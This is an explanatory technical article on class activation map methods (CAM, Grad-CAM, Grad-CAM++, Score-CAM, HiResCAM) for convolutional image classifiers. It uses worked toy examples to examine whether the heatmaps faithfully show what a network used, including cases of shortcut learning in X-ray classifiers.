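# Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and HiResCAM: how faithfully class activation maps show what a network used

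## What a class activation map shows and what would make it faithful

A class activation map is a heatmap laid over an image to show which regions led a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, to predict a particular class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the technique in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and HiResCAM belong to the large family of methods that grew from it. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers that generate, refine, evaluate or analyze such maps, leaving out papers that only print one as an illustration.

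People use class activation maps either to learn what a network relied on or to find objects in images without needing anyone to draw boxes around them. A map can serve one purpose well and the other badly, and much of the disagreement over which method is best comes from confusing the two purposes.

### From image to class score

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. The network slides each filter across the image and computes at every position how well the patch underneath matches the filter's pattern. The resulting grid of activations is a feature map, or channel. Filters in each later layer slide over the previous layer's feature maps, so early filters tend to respond to edges and later ones to more complex patterns such as wheels or faces.

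The grid shrinks as the image passes through the network. GoogLeNet, one of the networks that Zhou and colleagues modified, ends with feature maps of only 7×7 cells. These cells keep the rough layout of the image, so the top-left cell still responds mainly to the top left of the image. On an image of 224×224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels. Enlarging the grid gives the finished heatmap its smooth outlines but adds no detail. Each cell also draws on a wider area than its own square, because every layer mixes in neighboring positions, so even a map that showed exactly how the network used each cell would show only approximately which pixels it used.

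The last part of the network, the head, turns the final feature maps into one score per class, called the class score or logit. A softmax or sigmoid function then converts the scores into probabilities. Most methods in the family explain the score rather than the probability, because under softmax the probability of one class also changes when another class's score changes.

Several of the methods also use the gradient, which is the rate at which a class score changes as an activation changes. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the score for "train" by 0.03, the gradient there is 3. Every position in every channel has its own gradient, so a channel's gradients form a grid the same size as the feature map. A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to an activation, not how much the activation contributes to the score. An activation of zero contributes nothing to a weighted sum,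 even if its gradient is large.

### The original class activation map

Zhou and colleagues' method works on networks with a particular kind of head. A global average pooling layer first reduces each feature map to its mean. A linear head, meaning a single fully connected layer, then multiplies each mean by a learned weight and adds up the products. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$, $w_k^c$ for the weight connecting channel $k$ to class $c$, and $N$ for the number of positions in the grid. The class score is

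$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) \right) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x,y} \left( \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) \right).$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of addition. The bracket on the right gives one number for each position, and those numbers are the class activation map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

The score is the mean of the map. (Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling step as a plain sum, which changes the map's relation to the score by a constant factor, and they set the head's bias term to zero after finding that it hardly affected classification.)

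In a toy network, the last layer has a 2×2 grid and two channels, one that responds to rails and one that responds to rows of windows. The image shows a train across the top half and tracks across the bottom half. For the class "train", the head's weights are 3 for rails and 1 for windows. For the class "bus", they are −1 for rails and 2 for windows.

| Position | Rails channel | Windows channel | Map for "train" | Map for "bus" |
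|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 6 | 0 | 18 | −6 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The channel means give a score for "train" of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, which is also the mean of the "train" map. Of the 28 units in that map, 24 lie in the bottom half, so this network identifies the train mostly by its tracks.

In this example, how much the network "used" a cell can be defined precisely as how far the score falls when both channels are set to zero there. Setting them to zero in the bottom-left cell lowers the "train" score by 18/4, from 7 to 2.5. The map predicts the fall exactly for any cell, because everything after the feature maps is addition and multiplication by fixed weights. Gradients give the same answer. Raising one rails activation by 1 raises the channel mean by 1/4 and the score by 3/4, wherever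 the activation is in the grid, so the gradient is the head's weight divided by the number of positions.

To get the head that makes the map exact, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers from existing networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. The drop was larger for AlexNet, whose top-5 error (the share of images for which the right class is not among the network's five best guesses) rose from 19.5% to 26.3%, and fell back to 20.9% only after they added two convolutional layers. The restriction matters less today because the widely used ResNet and DenseNet families already have this kind of head, as Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They add that on such networks the original method, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM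 all give the same heatmap when applied to the last convolutional layer.

### Faithfulness and localization

Faithfulness is how well a heatmap marks what the network used for its prediction, whether or not that is the object. Localization is how well the heatmap marks the object named by the class. The toy network's "train" map is as faithful as a map on a 2×2 grid can be, but it localizes the train poorly because it marks the tracks. Zhou and colleagues' method draws a box around every position above 20% of the map's maximum. That threshold is 3.6 here, so the box covers the bottom half of the image and misses the train entirely.

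Draelos and Carin use the same case to argue that a faithful map should highlight the tracks if the network used tracks, and the water if it identified a boat by water. Class activation maps do highlight such surroundings in practice. In *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) searched the maps for what they called distractors, things that regularly appear alongside an object. They grouped the regions that the maps assigned to a class by the similarity of their feature-map activations, and asked a person to label each group as object or distractor. At least one group was a distractor in 182 of the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge. Removing those regions raised the share of correctly placed boxes from 42% to 80% for speedboats and from 32% to 60% for snowmobiles. On a second dataset, PASCAL VOC, only boats and trains had serious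 distractors. A segmentation network retrained on the corrected maps gained 10.0 points of overlap with the true train outlines on the validation images and 18.9 points on the test images.

Kolesnikov and Lampert treated the tracks as an error to clean up, which is right for finding trains. But the cleaned map is worse for auditing the classifier, because the classifier has not changed and its score still rises when it is shown tracks.

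Conversely, a map can get a good localization score by marking the wrong thing. A few classes, such as bath towels, got worse boxes once the distractors were gone. A box around the whole person often overlaps the towel's true box by more than half, which is enough to count as correct.

Zhou and colleagues described their maps as showing the regions a network uses, but tested them mainly by localization. Their best network reached a top-5 localization error of 37.1% on the ImageNet test set, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet and 26.7% for a GoogLeNet that were both trained with box annotations. This is a good result for a network trained without boxes, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if the network recognizes objects by the objects themselves. People usually read a heatmap to find out whether that is true.

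Draelos and Carin therefore reject overlap with object outlines as a measure of faithfulness. They argue that nobody can draw the correct answer by hand, since anyone who could outline what a network used would not need the heatmap. In their view, only a mathematical proof about a given type of network can establish that a method is faithful to it. The proof takes two lines of algebra for the pooled network above, but many networks have heads for which no such proof exists, and people want heatmaps for those too. The alternative is to build test cases in which the answer is known in advance.

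### Looking for shortcuts

The distinction matters most to someone who suspects a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has nothing to do with the condition itself. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. The network scored an AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one) of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking the pooled images only by which hospital system they came from gave an AUC of 0.861.

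Zech and colleagues trained a second network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from the two large systems. Its class activation maps, on a 7×7 grid, highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. A method that moved the highlight toward the lungs would have hidden this.

The mapped network predicted the hospital, so the maps show that the token was available as a shortcut, not that the pneumonia network used it. The maps of individual images had also been adjusted to highlight only the strongest regions, but on average, 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Someone who saw only the bright corner might crop out the token and think that solved the problem.

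It is better to treat a heatmap as a hypothesis to test. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes such a test, in which researchers swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and changed significantly more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. A highlight on the correct organ does not rule out a shortcut either. Based on maps from SHAP, a different explanation method, *Mask of Truth* reports that its chest X-ray classifiers used both the heart and the patient's pacemaker to predict an enlarged heart.

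Industrial data may have the same problem. *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (2026) examines wafer maps, which record which chips on a silicon wafer failed testing. Engineers sort these maps by type of defect. A classifier that received only the layout of the chips, with no information about which had failed, still reached a macro-F1 of 0.3829 (a score averaged over the defect classes that accounts for both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). The paper leaves open whether this is a quirk of the dataset or whether certain layouts are prone to certain defects. A faithful heatmap could show whether a classifier relied on the layout, but not whether the layout was a legitimate clue.

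Some shortcuts have no particular location in the image, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap would not reveal them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a detector of manufacturing defects that compares each image with stored images of good products. The detector is not a convolutional network, and they explained it with layer-wise relevance propagation rather than a class activation map. Most of the highlighted pixels lay on the actual defects, which made the detector look sound. A breakdown by spatial frequency showed that it also depended on irrelevant fine-grained detail. When they switched to an image-resizing method that smooths such detail away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

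Planting a shortcut gives a firmer check because the experimenter knows what the network learned. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) does this with a white square in the corner of the image that marks the class "automobile". The peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the 5×5-pixel corner on 100% of test images with the square and on 92% of those without it. A method that lit up the corner regardless of the image would produce the same 92%, although the textbook counts that figure as a success because the network had come to depend on the corner.

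### What the methods have in common

Eshghi and colleagues write the common form of the family as a weighted sum of feature maps, usually followed by a step that removes negative values:

$$L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c \, f_k(x,y) \right).$$

ReLU, the rectifier, replaces every negative number with zero. The result is enlarged to the size of the image and scaled to run from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues' formula has no rectifier. In the "bus" column of the table, the raw map is 4, 4, −6 and −2. Rectifying and scaling it leaves the top half at full brightness and the bottom half blank, although the score for "bus" is 0. The heatmap no longer shows that the rails counted against the class, or that the positive and negative evidence cancelled out. Its brightness ranks positions within one image and does not measure how high the class scored.

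The methods differ mainly in how they set the channel weight $\alpha_k^c$. The original map takes it from the linear head. Grad-CAM averages the channel's gradients over all positions, and Score-CAM runs the network on masked copies of the image and uses the resulting scores. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position instead of using one weight per channel. LayerCAM, another variant, does the same with only the positive gradients.

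Whether a map's channel weights should vary by position depends on the network's head. Global average pooling treats every position alike, so one weight per channel loses nothing. A head with separate weights for each position can give rails a positive weight at the bottom of an image and zero weight at the top, which a single weight for the rails channel can't represent.

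## Computing a Grad-CAM heatmap

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping to networks that lack a pooled head. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights of that head with averaged gradients, which can be computed for any convolutional network without changing or retraining it. Each heatmap takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on a ResNet-50 in about 30 minutes.

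The steps are easiest to follow on a network small enough to work out by hand. Its last convolutional layer produces two 2×2 feature maps, $A_1$ and $A_2$ (the $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the formulas). Unlike the pooled head in the train example, its linear head has a separate weight for every position in each map. It has no bias term. For one image and one class, the activations and the head's weights are:

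$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The class score is the sum of every activation times its weight. The top-left cell adds 4 × 2 = 8 and the top-right cell adds 4 × 1 = 4, so the score is 12. The bottom-right cell has an activation of 4 in $A_1$, but its weight is zero in both channels, so it adds nothing.

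### Choosing a class and a layer

Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, which need not be the class the network predicted. Cai uses the predicted class by default, because people often don't have the true label and may want to understand a wrong prediction. In one example, a ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The "hammerhead" map highlighted only the tail, whereas the maps of correctly classified sharks covered the whole body, so the tail may have caused the mistake. When a network misclassifies an image, Selvaraju and colleagues map both the predicted class and the correct one. They also apply the method to outputs other than class scores, such as a word in an image caption or the answer to a question about an image.

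Grad-CAM heatmaps are usually computed at the last convolutional layer, because any fully connected layers after it discard the layout of the image. Earlier layers often have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps get steadily worse at picking out the class as the layers get earlier. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between adjacent layers with the same grid size, but maps from earlier blocks with a different grid size no longer singled out the cat or the dog in the image.

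Choosing an earlier layer can also lose information when the gradients are averaged. At the last layer of a network with a pooled head, a channel's gradient is the same at every position, so averaging changes nothing. At earlier layers, more filters and rectifiers lie between an activation and the score, and the gradients generally differ from place to place. Someone who maps an earlier layer of a ResNet to get a sharper picture therefore averages away these differences.

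### Class score or probability

The forward pass gives the activations and the class scores. Grad-CAM then computes gradients of the chosen class's pre-softmax score. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that some existing code uses gradients of the softmax probability instead, which can change the heatmap considerably.

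If $S_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the probability of class $c$ responds to the scores as follows:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial S_i} = p_c(\delta_{ic} - p_i),$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i$ and $c$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. Raising a class's own score raises its probability, and raising any other score lowers it. Cai works out what this does to the map. Write $M_c$ for the map of class $c$ computed from its score, before ReLU. The map computed from its probability is

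$$M_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{j \neq c} p_j \,(M_c - M_j).$$

The probability map is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's map and each of the other classes' maps, with ReLU then applied. Suppose "train" and "bus" were the only classes in the earlier toy network. The "train" map was 2, 2, 18 and 6, and the "bus" map was 4, 4, −6 and −2. The differences are −2, −2, 24 and 8, so the top half of the probability map is blank after ReLU. The windows there raise the score for "train" but raise the score for "bus" more, so they lower the probability of "train".

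A score map marks whatever supports a class, while a probability map marks whatever favors that class over the others. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Cai found that the score map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not.

Probability maps fail when the network is very confident. All the $p_j$ in the formula are then close to zero, so the map fades. In the toy network, the differences are multiplied by about 0.0009. Cai shows an image that a ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The animal was highlighted in the score map but not in the probability map. In exact arithmetic, scaling the map to run from 0 to 1 would undo the fading, but the single-precision numbers that networks commonly use round $1 - 10^{-15}$ to 1.

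Taking the logarithm of the probability makes little difference, because it divides every gradient by the same number, $p_c$, which scaling removes. Lerma and Lucas saw almost no change in their example. Cai instead adds the class score to the log probability, which keeps the map from fading while still subtracting some of the evidence for other classes. With a sigmoid output, each probability depends on only one score, so all its gradients change by the same factor. The choice between score and probability therefore hardly matters unless the network is confident enough for rounding to interfere.

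Lerma and Lucas also raise an objection to score maps. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies with the image, it changes the gradients of the scores. Two networks that give identical probabilities for an image and all similar images can therefore have very different score maps. For this reason they generally prefer probabilities, but they make an exception for Grad-CAM because of the fading. The score is the safer default, as long as the reader remembers that a highlighted region may support several classes at once. Mapping the runner-up class as well will show whether the region also supports that class.

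### Averaging the gradients

A backward pass gives the gradients, and Grad-CAM averages them over the $N$ positions of each channel to get the channel weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}.$$

In the running example the head is linear, so the gradient at each position is simply the head's weight there. The average of $W_1$ is 2/4 = 0.5 and the average of $W_2$ is 1/4 = 0.25. Multiplying each feature map by its channel weight and adding the results gives the map:

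$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}+0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Selvaraju and colleagues compared a few alternatives by their top-1 localization error on ImageNet, the share of images for which the network's first guess or the box drawn from its heatmap is wrong. Using the largest gradient in each channel instead of the mean gave an error of 59.96%, compared with 59.65% for standard Grad-CAM. Averaging the gradients' absolute values gave a lower error, 58.19%, but the maps looked worse. They noted that most ImageNet images show only one class, so the test barely penalizes a map that fails to tell classes apart. None of the variants they reported kept a separate gradient for each position, so the comparison doesn't measure what is lost by averaging over positions.

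### Rectifying, enlarging and scaling

ReLU comes next and leaves the running example unchanged, because its map has no negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues applied ReLU to show only evidence for the class, and argued that negative cells probably belong to other objects. Leaving out ReLU raised the localization error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

That is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects, but an auditor may need the negative evidence it removes. Selvaraju and colleagues recover this evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them. The resulting map highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. For "bus" in the toy network, it would highlight the rails. Plotting the map before ReLU, with different colors for positive and negative values, shows both kinds of evidence at once.

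Applying ReLU after the sum also affects the heatmap. If one channel adds 3 at a cell and another subtracts 3, Grad-CAM leaves the cell blank, whereas rectifying each channel first would give it a value of 3. Cai defends Grad-CAM's order because the sign of the total indicates whether a position helps or hurts the class.

The next step enlarges the map to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. On a 224×224 image, one cell of a 14×14 grid covers 16×16 pixels, a quarter of the area of a cell in a 7×7 grid. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed some very thin bicycles, and suggested that a 14×14 grid was too coarse to capture them. Interpolation also creates values between the centers of the cells. In the running example, the center of the enlarged map gets the average of all four cells, 1.25,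 which makes it brighter than the top-right cell, even though that cell supplies a third of the score.

To add fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that traces positive gradients back to individual pixels. The product, which they call Guided Grad-CAM, can show a cat's stripes and ears, but this detail is weak evidence about the network. Draelos and Carin cite tests that plain Grad-CAM passed but Guided Grad-CAM failed, because Guided Grad-CAM still gave convincing pictures after researchers had replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones.

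Finally, dividing by the largest value scales the map to run from 0 to 1. The finished heatmap for the running example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Doubling every weight in the head would double the score to 24 but leave this heatmap unchanged. Weak evidence can therefore look as bright as strong evidence when comparing heatmaps for different images, or for different classes on the same image.

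A Grad-CAM heatmap can be bright and well placed even for a class to which the network gives almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog until a VGG-16 network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$ and that of "tiger cat" to about $7 \times 10^{-17}$, yet the Grad-CAM maps for those two classes still marked the dog and the cat. The researchers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to such tampering. The map for "airliner" seemed to highlight the background.

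Comparing images or classes requires the unscaled values. Selvaraju and colleagues used them in one test, where they decided whether a class was present in an image from the maximum of its map.

### Why an unused cell can be the hottest

The top-left and bottom-right cells tie for the highest value in the finished heatmap. This is misleading, because setting the bottom-right cell's activations to zero leaves the score at 12. Doing the same to only the top-left cell lowers the score to 4, and doing it to only the top-right cell lowers the score to 8.

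The channel weight of 0.5 for $A_1$ comes entirely from the top-left cell, the only cell where the head uses that channel. Grad-CAM applies this weight to the whole of $A_1$, including the bottom-right cell, where the head doesn't use the channel. As Draelos and Carin explain, a single weight can only rescale a channel's pattern or, if the weight is negative, invert it. It can't make one active cell count and another not, so importance spreads to every cell where the channel is active. HiResCAM, which skips the averaging, gives 8 and 4 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row.

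The brightness of the unused cell depends on the channel's activation there, which has no effect on the score. If that activation rose from 4 to 8, the score would still be 12, but the cell would become twice as bright as any other. If it fell to 0, the heatmap would be correct. This kind of error therefore occurs only when a channel's gradients differ between positions and the channel is active where its gradient is small.

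Averaging can also hide the sign of the evidence. Suppose the head's weight for $A_1$ at the bottom right were −1 instead of 0. That cell would now lower the score by 4, to 8. The average gradient of $A_1$ would be 0.25, and the map would be

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cell that counts against the class would look as important as the two that support it, and ReLU could not remove it because its value in the map is positive. With a weight of −2, the gradients of $A_1$ would average to zero, so the channel would vanish from the map even though it adds 8 to the score in one corner and subtracts 8 in the other.

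Draelos and Carin think Grad-CAM's averaging was probably modeled on the pooling step in the original class activation map. Cai defends the averaging on the grounds that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, whereas feature maps reliably keep the layout of the image. Averaging may be reasonable when several layers separate the mapped layer from the score. But with a linear head, the gradients are exactly the weights the network uses to compute the score, so there is no noise for averaging to remove. Draelos and Carin found the same fault in trained networks with such heads.

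### The original evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing their heatmaps with occlusion maps, which they made by covering one patch of the image at a time, running the network again and recording how much the class score changed. They tried square patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and considered 35 pixels a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Occlusion measures how the network responds, unlike a heatmap's overlap with an object.

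Across 2,510 images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation set, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. (Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) The figures for earlier methods were 0.220 for c-MWP (which traces a class back through the network using probabilities), 0.208 for the original class activation map and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. On a network that answers questions about images, the correlation was 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for guided backpropagation.

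Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the earlier methods, but its lead over the original class activation map is hard to interpret. The two methods use equivalent channel weights on any network with a pooled head, so the gap must come from something else, such as the different network the original method requires or the use of ReLU.

A correlation of 0.254 is also low enough that individual heatmaps can be seriously wrong. In the running example, removing each cell in turn lowers the score by 8, 4, 0 and 0, while the Grad-CAM values are 2, 1, 0 and 2. The rank correlation between these two lists is 0.39, although one of the two hottest cells has no effect on the score. Four cells are too few for a real comparison, but they show that a heatmap can have a positive correlation and still contain the fault caused by averaging the gradients. An average over thousands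 of images doesn't show which heatmaps have this fault.

Occlusion maps can also miss important regions. If either of two regions is enough to identify the object, covering just one barely changes the score, so the map shows neither as important.

To test whether the heatmaps help people, Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one, 43 workers looked at visualizations of images that contained exactly two kinds of object, and chose which of the two each visualization showed. The study used four methods on 90 pairs of image and class, and collected nine ratings for each of the 360 visualizations. Workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Combining Grad-CAM with deconvolution, another pixel-level method, raised accuracy from 53.33% to 60.37%. Guessing would give about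 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM did much better than guided backpropagation but only modestly better than chance.

In the other study, 54 workers compared two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both had classified correctly. They saw one visualization from each network and rated which seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive scores favoring VGG-16. The average was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation. Workers could therefore pick out the better network even from guided backpropagation alone, which doesn't use Grad-CAM.

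Both studies tested Guided Grad-CAM rather than plain Grad-CAM, so their results depend partly on fine detail that can remain after the network is randomized. More importantly, the workers could not know which regions either network had used. If a heatmap covered the whole object when the network had used only a small part of it, the workers would probably have found the class easier to name and thought the network more reliable, and neither study could have counted this as an error.

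Selvaraju and colleagues' best evidence that Grad-CAM is useful is a case in which heatmaps led them to a gender bias in their training data. They trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a gender-balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy rose to 90%. The heatmaps helped them decide what to check, but the evidence that gender was the problem came from counting the training images and retraining the network.

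## How Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM weight the channels

Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM change how Grad-CAM weights each channel but keep the rest of the method. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of a channel's gradients with a weighted average, and Score-CAM uses no gradients. Both methods still multiply each channel's whole feature map by a single number.

### Why Grad-CAM++ reweights the gradients

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) argue that Grad-CAM's averaging step causes two problems. When an image contains several objects of the same class, the heatmap often misses some of them, and when there is only one, the heatmap may cover just part of it.

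The Grad-CAM++ paper gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is present, using three feature maps of 80 positions each. The object activates 15 positions in one map, 4 in another and 2 in the last. The activation and the gradient are both 1 at those positions and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest region appears 7.5 times fainter than the largest. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, the resulting map is unfaithful as well as poorly localized, because setting any one of the 21 active positions to zero lowers the score by the same amount.

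Grad-CAM++ gives each position a coefficient $\beta_k(x,y)$ and drops negative gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{x,y} \beta_k(x,y)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\right).$$

Here $Y_c$ is the class score or a smooth function of it. If every coefficient were $1/N$, the weights would be those of Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. In the illustration, dividing by the number of positions with a positive gradient instead of by all 80 would give every channel a weight of 1 and make the three regions equally bright.

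### From third derivatives to a simple fraction

To find coefficients for real networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues require the weights to reproduce the score when they multiply the summed feature maps. Write $F_k$ for the sum of all activations in channel $k$. The requirement is

$$Y_c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c F_k.$$

They substitute the formula for $\alpha_k^c$, leave out the ReLU and differentiate both sides twice with respect to a single activation, treating the coefficients as constants. With primes for derivatives with respect to that activation, this gives

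$$Y'' = 2\beta Y'' + F_k\,\beta\,Y''', \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{Y''}{2Y'' + F_k Y'''}.$$

With a linear head, the class score has no second or third derivative, and the fraction becomes 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this by taking $Y_c = \exp(S_c)$, on the grounds that any smooth function of the score will do. If the layers after the feature maps are linear or use ReLU, the second derivative of $S_c$ itself is zero. Writing $g$ for the gradient of $S_c$ at the position in question, the derivatives of the exponential are then

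$$Y' = e^{S_c} g, \qquad Y'' = e^{S_c} g^2, \qquad Y''' = e^{S_c} g^3.$$

The factor $e^{S_c}$ cancels, which leaves only powers of the ordinary gradient:

$$\beta = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + F_k g^3} = \frac{1}{2 + F_k g}.$$

Where the gradient is zero, the code sets the coefficient to zero. The channel weight also contains a factor of $e^{S_c}$, but this factor is the same for every channel, so scaling the heatmap removes it. Grad-CAM++ therefore needs one backward pass, like Grad-CAM.

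In the illustration with 80 positions, this formula gives weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The smallest region is 57% as bright as the largest, compared with 13% under Grad-CAM.

In the running example, channel $A_1$ has a total activation of 8 and one nonzero gradient, 2, so its coefficient is 1/(2 + 16) and its weight is 2/18, or about 0.111. Channel $A_2$ has a total of 4 and a gradient of 1, which gives 1/6, or about 0.167. The map is

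$$0.111\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}+0.167\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.44&0.67\\0&0.44\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-right cell, which the network doesn't use, is as bright as the top-left cell, which supplies two thirds of the score. The top-right cell, which supplies one third, is now the brightest.

The unused cell causes this reversal. A channel with a single positive gradient $g$ gets a weight of $g/(2 + F_k g)$, which is always below $1/F_k$, so more activity in a channel lowers its maximum weight. Half of the activity in $A_1$ is in the unused cell. Without it, the channel's weight would be 0.2, and the top-left cell would be the brightest at 0.8. Activity in an unused cell produces false heat in that cell under both methods, but under Grad-CAM++ it also dims the cells that matter.

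Dropping the negative gradients has mixed effects. When the head weight for $A_1$ at the bottom right is −2, the channel vanishes from Grad-CAM's map. Grad-CAM++ drops the −2 and keeps the top-left cell, but it also keeps the bottom-right cell at the same brightness, although that cell now lowers the score by 8.

### Whether the coefficients matter

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, argue that the derivation is wrong and that the coefficients make little difference. The requirement gives only one equation per class but has an unknown for every position in every channel, so infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy it. The coefficients also depend on the activations, so they can't be treated as constants. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides with $\alpha$ held constant, which gives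 $\alpha = 2x$ instead of $x$. Even if the coefficients were constant, the derivation would leave out the cross-derivatives between different activations.

The running example confirms that the coefficients don't meet the requirement they are derived from. The weighted sums should add up to $Y_c = e^{12}$, but they add up to 1.56 times that (8 × 0.111 + 4 × 0.167 = 1.56).

The derivation also gives no reason to choose $\exp(S_c)$ over $\exp(\lambda S_c)$ with some other positive $\lambda$. Lerma and Lucas point out that all of these functions are equally smooth, and that including $\lambda$ changes the coefficient to $1/(2 + \lambda F_k g)$. In the running example, the top-left cell is brighter than the top-right when $\lambda$ is below 1/4 and dimmer when $\lambda$ is above 1/4, as it is with the standard choice of 1.

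The formula may work well despite its faulty derivation, so Lerma and Lucas also looked at the coefficients it produces in a trained VGG-16. If $F_k g$ is small compared with 2, every coefficient is close to 1/2, and scaling the heatmap removes that constant. The method then reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero before averaging, which they call Grad-CAM⁺. For one sample image, most values of $F_k g$ in the last convolutional layer lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. The coefficients also clustered around 1/2 across 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers.

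They then multiplied each image by its heatmap, ran the network on the result and compared the probabilities of the correct class. The comparison covered the 4,219 images on which the network had originally given that class a probability above 0.5. With heatmaps from class-score gradients, the probability was on average (geometric mean) 1.24 times as high for Grad-CAM++ as for Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high for Grad-CAM⁺. The probability for Grad-CAM++ was only 1.06 times that for Grad-CAM⁺, or 1.01 times with heatmaps from gradients of the probability. Most of Grad-CAM++'s advantage over Grad-CAM on this test therefore came from dropping the negative gradients.

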